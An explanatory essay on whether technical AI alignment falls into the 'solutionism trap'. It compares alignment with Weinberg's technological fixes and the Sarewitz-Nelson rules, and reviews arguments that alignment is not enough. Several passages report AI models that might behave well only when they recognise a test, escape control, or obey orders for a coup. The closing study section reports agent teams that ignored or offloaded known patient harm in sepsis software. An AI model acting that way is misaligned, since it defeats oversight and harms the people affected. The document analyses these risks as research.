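# The solutionism trap: is technical alignment the right answer to AI risk?

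## What is the solutionism trap, and how is it said to apply to AI risk?

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. Five researchers gave it that name in 2019, in a paper about fairness in machine learning. Critics have since applied the idea to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. They argue that the field treats catastrophic risk as an engineering problem and neglects other options, such as not building the most dangerous systems, limiting where companies may deploy them, or changing the institutions that control them.

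The engineering in question is mostly technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. For example, researchers train models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, or monitor what a model does once people are using it. A system can meet this definition even if the intentions are bad. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) describes technical alignment as the capacity to carry out an operator's intentions faithfully, and adds that a system with this capacity may still deepen inequality or weaken democratic norms.

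AI governance means the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that determine which AI systems people build and how they use them. It is broader than regulation, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the term to include technical standards, audits, competition policy and government purchasing. A restriction is any non-technical limit on AI, from a complete halt in development to a rule about who may use a particular model.

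Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also applies the term to agents, which are systems built on such models that carry out tasks with little supervision, and to groups of agents working together. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier model more precisely, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

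There is no agreed threshold for how much harm makes an AI risk catastrophic. The California act sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, those losses would come from a single incident. Many people in the dispute over solutionism mean far greater harm, up to the loss of human control over AI or human extinction.

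### A question that designers never reach

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* for computer scientists who try to make automated decisions fair. Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore everything outside it. A fairness researcher with this training takes a model that scores job applicants or defendants, defines fairness mathematically, and adjusts the model until it meets the definition. Selbst and colleagues objected that fairness is a property of courts and employers, and that the software is only one part of either.

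They described five traps that come from defining the system too narrowly. The four besides solutionism are framing (modelling only part of the system that has to be fair), portability (moving a tool into a setting it does not suit), formalism (reducing a disputed idea to a formula), and the ripple effect (overlooking how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it).

A designer falls into the solutionism trap by starting from the technology and adding more and more of the social setting to the model. Done well, this can improve the technology and may produce useful claims about fairness. But every version of the system still includes the tool, so the designer never has occasion to ask whether anyone should build it. Selbst and colleagues link this to the saying about the hammer and the nail and to "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's pejorative term. The physicist Alvin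 Weinberg's "technological fix" is an older, related term with a more favourable meaning. Selbst and colleagues also cite Eric Baumer and M. Silberman, who argued in 2011 that the right conclusion for a designer is sometimes to design nothing.

The solutionism trap is failing to consider whether to build something and what the alternatives are. Someone who considers both and decides to build has not fallen into it, even if the decision turns out badly.

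The paper's running example is pretrial risk assessment. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail, or keep the defendant in jail until trial. In many places the judge sees a score from a statistical model that predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing and sometimes whether they will commit another crime in the meantime. A developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the difference in treatment between racial groups stays below some percentage.

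That guarantee holds only if judges follow the score, and they do so inconsistently. If they overrule the score more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may be meaningless. Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that white defendants in Kentucky gained more than Black defendants from the introduction of risk assessment, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. The difference came from the judges' responses, not from greater racial bias in the tool.

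Selbst and colleagues wanted designers to start with the social goal, which in this case was to reduce pretrial detention, rather than with adding the judges to the model, as a fairness researcher might. They say the designer should compare a proposed score with other algorithms, with what judges and probation officers already do, and with policies that would make the score unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes. A court that adopts this presumption has much less need to predict how those defendants will behave, and so much less need for a fair way to predict it. The comparison may still favour the score, or the designer may have no choice, as in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a risk assessment tool for sentencing. In either case the designer goes ahead with the score and works through the other traps.

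Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which starting from technology fails, however careful the designer is. The first is when the goal is politically contested or shifting. A programmer has to fix a definition of fairness in order to write code, and that definition stays in the code after voters, courts or a new local government have adopted another. The second is when the social setting is too complex to model, either because it depends on things nobody can measure or because modeling it would take an impossible amount of computation. Approximations are then as likely to make matters worse as better, and when the stakes are high, they advise studying the likely effects before introducing anything.

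They advise researchers to consider the five traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution suits the situation at all. They also want researchers to publish their answers as limitations of the work.

The evidence on the courtroom example is mixed. Narayanan cites a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with algorithmic predictions. In their simulations, using the predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, which is a serious argument for building the tool. But when Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail, the answers implied that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded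 that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. If they are right, the most important reform is to detain far fewer people, and a better score is secondary.

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes fairness work on hiring software as "a bandage for a bandage", because it patches a tool that itself covers up a broken process. But Narayanan concedes that nobody has a good way to test whether such patches delay deeper reform or merely fail to bring it about.

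### From the courtroom to AI safety

*Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (Pi, 2025), a short commentary by a University of Warwick researcher, explicitly applies the solutionism trap to AI safety. It lists three symptoms of solutionism in the field.

Some researchers assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is bound to arrive. They ask how to make AGI safe, but not whether the public wants it. Pi points out that experts disagree widely about whether AGI is near or even feasible. Pi also notes that treaties and ethical rules came to limit research on nuclear weapons and human embryos, as well as the uses of that research. Pi argues that treating AGI as certain helps make it so.

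Pi also accuses the field of neglecting power. Companies that are trying to build AGI pay for safety research and hire independent safety researchers, which in Pi's view helps make it acceptable to ask how to deploy AGI safely but not whether to develop it. Many of the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities share funders with the policy institutes that recommend such testing as the main way to govern AI.

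The remaining symptom is rule by experts, which Pi illustrates with international meetings. At the UK's AI Safety Summit, a select group met behind closed doors while civil society had a separate event called the AI Fringe. Another gathering, in San Francisco, was invitation-only. Pi prefers the French AI Action Summit, whose organisers collected more than 10,000 contributions from citizens and consulted 200 experts, although most of those views came from Europe and America.

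These complaints are recognisable, but it is less clear that they are about solutionism, as Lotje Siffels (2025) of Radboud University objected in a public review of the commentary. The belief that AGI is inevitable is technological determinism, which is a different mistake because a determinist thinks nobody can stop the technology, whereas a solutionist has not thought of stopping it. Siffels also wondered whether truly independent evaluators could solve the problem of company influence without changing the technical framing. Another reviewer, Micha Elsner (2025) of Ohio State University, suggested that the critical research Pi calls for may already exist, written by people who avoid the label "AI safety".

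Siffels's objection seems right, and it limits what Pi's examples can prove. For instance, evidence that companies have too much influence over safety research does not show that safety researchers have overlooked non-technical solutions.

The comparison with the courtroom does fit in one respect. Much like fairness researchers working on the risk score, alignment researchers are improving a technology that they may be taking for granted. Selbst and colleagues' two warning signs are also present. People disagree about whose intentions AI should serve, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that widespread use of AI may change the values by which people later judge it. On complexity, Großmann cites worst-case results in computer science that make it seem unlikely that a general procedure could certify alignment under every condition an AI system might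 meet.

The comparison fails when someone declines to build. A county can rid itself of a risk score by deciding against it, but a company or country that decides against frontier AI does not stop its rivals, whose systems may endanger everyone. Many parties therefore have to agree not to build and then keep to that agreement. Critics can accept this and still maintain that safety researchers should have asked whether to build at all, but their alternative is much harder to bring about than a presumption of release, which a single legislature could enact.

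### Three claims in one charge

Critics of alignment research often conflate three claims. Casper, a safety researcher addressing colleagues, makes all three in a few paragraphs of *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*.

**(a) Alignment research crowds out other options.** On this view, money, talent and political attention go to alignment at the expense of regulation, restriction and democratic oversight. Casper attributes this partly to culture, since the field has always consisted largely of technical people trained to work on well-posed technical problems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to funding, including $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy directed to safety research with a focus on alignment. It also argues that the prospect of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all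 intellectual tasks) has pushed aside questions of democratic governance. The $336 million shows that alignment is well funded, but showing that it crowds out other options would also require knowing what the same funders and researchers would otherwise have done. Narayanan ran into the same difficulty with fairness.

**(b) Solved alignment would not be enough.** Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Casper compares AI to nuclear technology, whose "alignment" problem engineers have more or less solved, in that reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. Großmann adds that AI systems that each behave as intended can still do harm together, through competition and feedback among machines, people and organisations. Some of this worry comes from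 within alignment research. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that too narrow a focus on "value alignment" holds out a false promise of a technological solution.

A person can overrate alignment without ignoring alternatives such as restricting AI development. Großmann's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann objects that the institute treats alignment as something to solve once, after which development can safely resume.

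**(c) Alignment research does harm by legitimising or speeding development.** In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung say that people often discuss alignment as a mainly scientific task that is clearly defined, is realistically achievable, and ends with a system either aligned or not. They argue that each of these assumptions may be false, and that together they may bias public decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. Casper is concerned that progress on alignment can bring powerful AI sooner, and that a model that reliably does what its operator wants is also more useful to an operator who wants to do harm.

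These claims support different advice. If alignment research crowds out other work, funders should rebalance their grants. If it is insufficient, governments need to build institutions alongside it, as Großmann recommends, and alignment researchers can carry on as before. Only claim (c) would count against alignment research that required no money or attention. Casper's position shifted between these claims under questioning in the comments below the essay. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist, said that present methods are more likely than not good enough already, and objected mainly that the leading companies' focus on alignment is out of proportion to its usefulness.

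The main reply, which commenters made to Casper, is that unless nobody ever builds superintelligence, someone will eventually have to know how to make it safe, whatever rules governments adopt in the meantime. Restricting AI development also takes technical work, because a government cannot enforce a limit without a way to check who is training what.

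## When do technological fixes for social problems work?

A problem with social causes can still have a technical solution. Engineers have sometimes succeeded where laws and persuasion had failed, and in the 1960s the physicist Alvin Weinberg built a general argument on such cases. Weinberg, who had helped design the first nuclear reactors for the Manhattan Project, popularised the term "technological fix" while directing Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

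### Weinberg's case for engineering around people

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in a socially unacceptable way. Solving it by "social engineering", which for him included law, education and moral appeals, means getting all those people to give up an immediate gain for a distant one. Technological engineering depends on far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

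It is also easier to tell whether a technical project has succeeded than a social one, as Weinberg's *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) had told an audience a few months earlier. A hydrogen bomb either goes off or does not, but nobody can say as definitely when a city has had enough renewal. The US government got a clear answer about nuclear-powered aircraft too. After spending about a billion dollars, it learned that they were too difficult to be worth pursuing.

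Weinberg defined a technological fix as one that either removes a social problem without requiring people to change their attitudes, or alters the problem so that it becomes easier to solve. He gave five main examples:

- **Poverty.** Marxists wanted to redistribute wealth. Mass production, automation and cheap energy instead produced so much that there was enough to go around, even with an unfair distribution. Weinberg conceded in the earlier lecture that this fix had taken a hundred years.
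- **War.** Preachers had failed to make people peaceful. The hydrogen bomb made a large war so dangerous to the leaders who might start one that they had a selfish reason to avoid it.
- **Population growth.** The contraceptive pill requires motivation every day, whereas a woman has to decide only once to accept an intrauterine device (IUD). India was distributing five million IUDs a year and hoped to reduce annual births from 20 million to 13 million.
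- **Water shortages.** Nuclear reactors could take the salt out of seawater, so nobody would have to persuade Californians to use less.
- **Road deaths.** Weinberg took this example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who held that safer cars would save lives sooner than teaching people to drive carefully.

The idea of a technological fix began with a cruder proposal, that the government air-condition slum dwellings. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found letters that Weinberg wrote about it just after the Watts riots of August 1965, a week of violence in Los Angeles set off by harsh police treatment of a Black motorist. Weinberg had noticed that riots seemed to come in hot weather. He suggested air conditioning to one of President Johnson's advisers and gave another official an estimate of $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted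 that the idea was superficial and possibly heartless. Its purpose was to prevent riots long enough for deeper social changes to take effect.

Weinberg promoted the general idea energetically. At least seven periodicals printed his 1966 speech within about a year. In 1968 he sent the main presidential candidates a plan for nuclear-powered complexes that would make fresh water, fertiliser and chemicals, and called it the "Apollo of the '70s".

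Others had made similar arguments before Weinberg. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, describes the Technocracy movement, whose leader Howard Scott liked to tell a story about passengers falling from the crowded running boards of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop the falls, until engineers built cars with no outside platform to stand on. Richard Meier, a chemist who turned to urban planning, wrote in 1956 that many social problems can be solved by restating them as scientific or engineering problems. Weinberg recognised his own view in this. But by 1969 Meier was criticising Weinberg's nuclear complexes, because earlier industrial schemes on that scale had been "dismal failures". Their planners had neglected laws, customs, education and management.

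### How the fixes turned out

Desalination is the clearest test, because Weinberg made numerical predictions. Removing the salt from a thousand gallons of seawater takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours. He expected very large reactors to supply energy at 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which makes the theoretical minimum energy cost about half a cent. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of fresh water, which left about 19 cents to cover construction, operation, water transport and energy losses. Weinberg had little doubt that many dry coasts would have huge desalting plants within ten to twenty years. He thought the price would eventually fall below 10 cents, cheap enough for farming.

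The first plant was planned for Bolsa Island, an artificial island off southern California. According to Resources' *Salty waters*, it would produce 150 million gallons a day, three times the combined capacity of the world's large land-based desalting plants, at about 22 cents per thousand gallons. The first unit would open in 1971. In May 1967, when the estimated cost was $444 million, President Johnson signed the bill authorising a start. According to the Los Angeles Times' local history column *In The Pipeline* (2011), the designers then had to strengthen the whole project because of a seismic report. This, along with rising wages and material prices, raised the estimate to $765 million. High costs and the withdrawal of the utility Southern California Edison led to the project's cancellation, according to the trade journal article *Bolsa project halted by high costs, SCE withdrawal forces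 cancellation* (1968).

Nobody built a combined power and water plant at any of the other available sites either, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A Cautionary Tale of Water and Power*. In 1991 the region's water wholesaler considered a desalination plant in Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *MWD Officials Say Desalination Plan Would Be Too Costly* put the likely price of its water at $1,600 an acre-foot including delivery, or about $4.90 per thousand gallons, more than six times the cost of treated water at the time.

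Desalination works. The Los Angeles Times' *Hold the Salt* noted that the Middle East had relied on it for nearly fifty years by the time southern California opened a pilot plant in the 1990s. California had cheaper water from rivers. The Soviet Union, Japan and India ran small nuclear desalting plants. Weinberg was wrong about an engineering question, the price of desalination on a vast scale. He had expected the difficulty to lie in changing people's habits, but the project failed before their habits mattered.

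With nuclear energy, the social problems that Weinberg had hoped to avoid came back. In 1973 he lost the directorship of Oak Ridge National Laboratory after publicly criticising reactor safety. In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), Weinberg still thought that reactors could meet the world's long-term need for energy, but he calculated that meltdowns would become frequent if the world relied on them. The leading estimate put the chance of a meltdown at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have an average of one meltdown every 200 years, which he considered acceptable, but the 10,000 reactors that a nuclear-powered world might need would have one every two years.

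Better engineering could lower the rate, but Weinberg thought nuclear power would also need institutions that lasted more or less forever. His model was the Dutch dike system, which dedicated professionals have maintained for about a thousand years. He wanted to confine reactors to a few large, permanent sites with expert staff. He thought technical measures against the spread of nuclear weapons were important but insufficient, and said governments would have to invent political ones.

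The public did not share Weinberg's enthusiasm for nuclear power, and its economics worsened too. Around the time of the 1979 reactor accident near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, The New York Review of Books described steeply rising construction costs and predicted that stricter safety rules would raise them further. In 1988 Weinberg wrote to a friend that the history of nuclear power seemed to support the view that "risky technology is incompatible with liberal democracy".

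His other examples had mixed results. Mass production made Americans much richer, yet roughly one in ten still lives below the official poverty line. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer objected in 1975 that poverty also depends on what other people have and on what the poor have come to expect, so more goods alone may not end it. India's IUD programme faltered within a few years, as women reported bleeding and received poor follow-up care. Annual births never fell to 13 million.

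No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, and Weinberg felt vindicated when the Cold War ended peacefully. But there is no comparable Cold War without the bomb to show whether it kept the peace, and if a peace that depends on the threat of annihilation fails even once, the result could be disastrous.

Safer cars are Weinberg's best example. American deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three quarters since 1966, and better vehicles account for much of the decline. But manufacturers had to be made to improve their cars by legislation, and a seat belt helps only those who wear it. Weinberg reported in 1978 that a social measure, the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, had probably saved 10,000 lives a year, although the government had introduced it to save oil. His least successful example may be the cigarette filter, which he thought was obviously easier than persuading people to stop smoking.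 Smokers compensated for filtered, low-tar cigarettes by inhaling more smoke, and lung cancer deaths fell only after millions had quit.

Weinberg anticipated much of this in 1966. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable", and to replace one social problem with another. In physics, a metastable state lasts until something disturbs it strongly enough, and his main example was the peace imposed by the hydrogen bomb. He agreed with his critics that "technology will never replace social engineering", but he thought it could give reformers more options and, above all, more time. He later added that social fixes also have harmful side effects, and go wrong more often than technical ones.

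Burns and Studer argued that some fixes, such as safer cars and the polio vaccine, succeed because they serve values that most people already hold. They also thought that Weinberg's method suited problems caused by earlier technology, such as road deaths, better than it suited poverty. On this view, AI risk is a promising candidate for a technical fix, because it comes from a technology and almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe.

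### What Morozov added

In 1966, Weinberg remarked that people would probably have worried much less about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as a neat solution. His critics could have used this against him, since it implies that the technology helped decide what counted as a problem.

In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), extracted in Policy Options, the writer Evgeny Morozov criticised what he called "solutionism". He took the word from architecture and urban planning, where it meant a preoccupation with impressive, narrow solutions to complicated and disputed problems. His central complaint was that engineers presume what the problem is without investigating it. He said this went beyond the proverb about the hammer and the nail, and it differs from the criticism of technological fixes that engineers have chosen the wrong remedy. Sometimes, he argued,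 there is no problem to solve, because the inefficiency or ambiguity that a new product removes from politics or everyday life was doing some good.

Morozov's example is online university courses in which students grade one another. These courses may provide education cheaply if education means acquiring facts, but they solve a different problem if it means learning to think critically. He cites research at Williams, a small American college, which found that personal contact with professors predicted students' intellectual success better than their grades or choice of subject did. He also warns that a cheap, quick fix can weaken support for more demanding reforms, since university administrators have to watch their costs. This claim is as hard to prove as the similar claim that alignment research crowds out other options.

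Morozov accepted that many of the problems solutionists tackle, including climate change and obesity, are real and urgent, and he did not recommend doing nothing about them. Alison Powell, who reviewed the book at the London School of Economics, found it inconsistent but thought solutionism was a stronger idea than its other main one, that people wrongly treat the internet as a model for everything else. She pointed out that this second idea left Morozov unable to discuss what might be new about the internet without exposing himself to his own criticism. She also wanted him to consider power more seriously.

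Morozov's argument is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because his boldest claim, that the problem may not be a problem, has little force when the problem is human extinction. His point about how problems are defined still matters. Describing the danger as machines with the wrong goals makes alignment research look like the obvious remedy, while describing it as companies building machines they cannot control makes regulation look like the obvious one. Selbst and colleagues defined the solutionism trap more narrowly, as the failure to consider alternatives to technology.

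### Three rules for telling good candidates from bad

Morozov explains how a fix can go wrong but gives little help in predicting which fixes will work. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson tried to identify which ones do in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, a 2008 *Nature* article. Nelson had long been interested in why people could put a man on the moon but not improve life in the ghetto, a puzzle that Yaqub (2015) restates.

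Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Both are very important and have been studied extensively. Vaccination has made enormous progress. But no method of teaching reading has won lasting and widespread acceptance, and there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective, even over a century, according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Sarewitz and Nelson drew three rules from this contrast.

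**The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect.** A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call the "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. A reading method also depends on the teacher, the child, the school and the home, so it may fail in one classroom after succeeding in another.

**People must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.** In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke gives the example of polio, which fell from almost 58,000 American cases in one year in the early 1950s to none in 2000. Results this clear let parents, doctors, insurers and governments cooperate without agreeing about much else.

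**Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.** Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have been improving it ever since. Reading instruction has no comparable core for research to improve.

The rules can lead to unexpected advice. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that, for climate change, Sarewitz and Nelson preferred research on removing carbon dioxide from the air to research on low-carbon energy. Machines that remove carbon dioxide act directly on the cause of warming. But the price of solar power has fallen sharply since 2008, while carbon removal remains expensive and small in scale, so on this evidence the advice looks weaker now.

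Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no standard device to improve. Nor do the rules guarantee success, since researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for four decades without producing an effective one. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising projects before choosing more carefully among the rest.

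Even a fix that meets all three rules needs people to accept it. Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) pointed out that distrust and geopolitics could keep excellent vaccines from millions of people. Sarewitz and Nelson claim only that a good fix helps to solve a problem while people go on disagreeing about values, not that technology escapes politics.

### Does technical alignment meet the rules?

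Whether alignment works as a fix depends on which catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. An AI might escape human control and pursue goals nobody gave it, or a small group of people might use a perfectly obedient AI to take power.

| Rule | AI that escapes control | People who use obedient AI to take power |
|---|---|---|
| The technology acts on the cause | Mostly met, but disputed | Not met if the group controls the AI's training; partly met otherwise |
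| People can agree on whether it worked | Disputed | Mostly not met |
| A standard technical core exists | Met for today's AI; disputed for superintelligence | Exists, but the AI's owners can undo its effects |

An AI might escape control because training left it with goals its developers did not intend and it resists their attempts to correct it. Alignment would act directly on the cause. Like a vaccine, it would also work in many settings, because every copy of the model would have the same training, whether the company using it was careful or careless.

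Alignment differs from a vaccine when only some developers use it. A vaccinated person is protected even if the neighbours are not, but a company that aligns its own model is still exposed to a rival's unaligned one, unless aligned AI can somehow stop unaligned models. Critics who see the race between companies as the real cause can therefore say that alignment treats a symptom. Whether they are right depends on why a developer would fail to align its model. If nobody knows how to align a powerful model, even a patient and responsible company will fail because it lacks that knowledge. The race is the cause if a method exists but is slow or expensive, and a company skips it to keep up with its rivals.

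Assessment is harder. Everyone would agree that losing control of an AI was a failure, but people need to know beforehand whether it will happen. Researchers can test a vaccine by counting the participants who fall ill, but a realistic trial of an AI that could overpower its developers might cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. Developers instead test weaker models, or place models in staged situations, and count how often they lie, disobey or evade monitoring. Bad behaviour in these tests is informative, but good behaviour is more ambiguous than a successful test of Weinberg's bomb, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could produce the same results as an aligned one.

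Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Developers can find dangerous tendencies and measure whether a remedy works if those tendencies appear first in weaker models and in milder forms, but tests will miss the most important failures if the tendencies appear only in models strong enough to act on them successfully. As in Weinberg's reactor arithmetic, a failure rate too low to notice in testing may also be unacceptable once millions of copies of a model are running.

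Alignment has a technical core in today's training and monitoring methods. Developers have improved these methods largely through practice, without a complete theory of why they work, but early vaccination had no such theory either. Researchers disagree about whether the methods will work for superintelligence, whose work people may be unable to judge. Casper is fairly optimistic about present methods, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is not.

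Bolsa Island is a warning for the optimists. Weinberg had working desalting plants, sound physics and a reasonable calculation, but the proposed plant was far larger than any that existed, and a seismic report invalidated the estimate. Similarly, evidence from success with today's models is weaker when applied to much more capable ones.

The clearest case in which aligned AI can still do harm is when someone uses it to take power. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Suppose AI systems could do these jobs and would follow any order from the person in charge. The danger would then come from that person's intention, which alignment does not change, and making the systems more obedient would remove one of the obstacles to a coup.

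The best technical answer is to train AI systems to refuse such orders, whoever gives them. Weinberg admired this kind of fix, which would remove an opportunity without trying to change human ambition, much as the redesigned streetcar removed the platform. It could work well against a customer who cannot alter the model, but would be much weaker against a government or company head who controls the training and could remove the refusal or never include it. Preventing that requires rules about who may change a model, and inspectors independent enough to enforce them.

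It is also difficult to agree on what counts as success. An order to cancel an election or arrest the judges is an easy case, but an order to enforce emergency powers, or to dismiss officials whom a new government considers disloyal, may look like a seizure of power to one party and lawful administration to another. In this respect the problem is more like education than polio. It is easier to assess whether a developer has secretly trained a model to favour a particular person. Auditors could look for such loyalty without first settling what makes a government legitimate, although they would need access to the model and perhaps to its training records.

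The methods used to train models to refuse other dangerous requests could also train them to refuse to help with a coup, so researchers have existing techniques to improve. But the most tested protections against tyranny are divided powers, independent courts, elections and civilian control of the army. Countries have developed these over centuries, mostly through political struggle, and a version that works in one country may fail in another.

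Almudi and colleagues suggest ruling out a technology that fails completely on any one rule, however well it does on the others. By that standard, alignment is a poor candidate for preventing a takeover by the people who control the AI. It remains a plausible candidate for preventing an AI from escaping control, though that judgment depends on disputed predictions about systems that do not yet exist.

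Sarewitz and Nelson say that governments should still fund research that falls short of their rules, but as exploration, which may succeed only in the long term and has a serious possibility of failure. For alignment, this would justify generous funding but not a plan to release much more powerful AI on the assumption that the research will succeed in time. Weinberg valued technological fixes because they gave society time to make slower political changes. If alignment turns out to be slow, governments will instead have to restrict AI to give researchers time to catch up.

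## Would solving technical alignment be enough to make AI safe?

Some critics say that a catastrophe could follow even if the research succeeds in time and developers can make any AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives three reasons: nobody has settled what AI should be aligned with, nobody can guarantee alignment in general even with a clear target, and AI systems that are each aligned could still do great harm together.

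### Can anyone define alignment, or guarantee it?

People often call an AI misaligned because something bad happened. Großmann objects that this makes the charge impossible to refute, since almost any harm can look unintended afterwards. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers would have been delighted. But if transformers later did severe harm, anyone who judges by outcomes would have to call that AI misaligned. Großmann wants developers to set the target beforehand, and compares this to negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known at the time.

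Choosing what to align AI with is difficult because people want incompatible things, cannot always say what they want, and change their minds, sometimes under the influence of AI. Some philosophers would therefore align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but points out that somebody then has to decide which processes are fair.

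This is a serious problem for giving AI "human values", but a less serious one for preventing a loss of control. A developer does not need a theory of justice to know that a model should not disable its own monitoring or copy itself to a stranger's computers, because almost every account of what people want rules out both. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions.

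The second step rests on results about computational complexity. In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. No known method for such problems stays fast in every case as the networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In a 2026 paper that Großmann cites, Agarwal considered AI systems with the full power of a general-purpose computer. Whether such a system meets a given alignment requirement on all possible inputs is undecidable, so no program can answer the question correctly for every system. A finite number of tests also cannot, in general, certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

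As Großmann says, these are worst-case results. They rule out a procedure that would work on every possible AI system, including those designed to be hard to check. They do not show that any particular system is misaligned or that nobody could verify it. Similarly, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do, often by writing them so that the proof is easy. Engineers might likewise build an AI they can check, although they did not build today's large models that way. The results also do not rule out evidence short of proof, which people rely on when they board an aeroplane.

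Großmann replies that such evidence may be too weak, because people use AI so much that even rare failures add up. But whether this is catastrophic depends on what the failures do. Society can tolerate a thousand bad answers a day but could not tolerate even one failure that was irreversible or that spread between copies of the model.

### Aligned parts and unsafe wholes

Großmann's third step does not depend on the other two, and it is the most important for claim (b). Großmann argues that alignment doesn't compose. Each part of a system can be aligned without the whole being safe, just as a wall of sound bricks can still fall down.

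One of Großmann's examples is software that directs police patrols. The police record more crime in the places they patrol, so the software sends more officers there. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this feedback loop can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Another example is public consultation. An assistant that helps one citizen write a comment is working as intended, but millions of such assistants could produce more comments than officials can read. The effort of writing used to limit the number of comments, so nobody had to plan for this many.

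One could try to align groups of AI systems as well as individual ones. Großmann thinks this only moves the problem, because an aligned group still has to deal with other groups, and with people and institutions whose incentives are changing.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this question by comparing a single AI agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model. One task was to write software that reads hospital records and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case would be fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient.

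The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much money to spend on saving lives, and teams chose differently from single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, software written by teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than software written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two less capable models.

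In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to trade popularity against accuracy, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who had tested these models one at a time could not have predicted how they would behave in teams, and a good result for one team would have been a poor guide to how another would behave.

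Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else. Agents assigned one module often never ran the finished program on patient records, so they did not find out how many patients it would miss. Agents that did find out sometimes ignored the problem or left it to a colleague. Across the models, teams scored 24 points lower than single agents on average. The gap fell to 4 points after statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour appeared in the recommender task but explained much less of the gap there.

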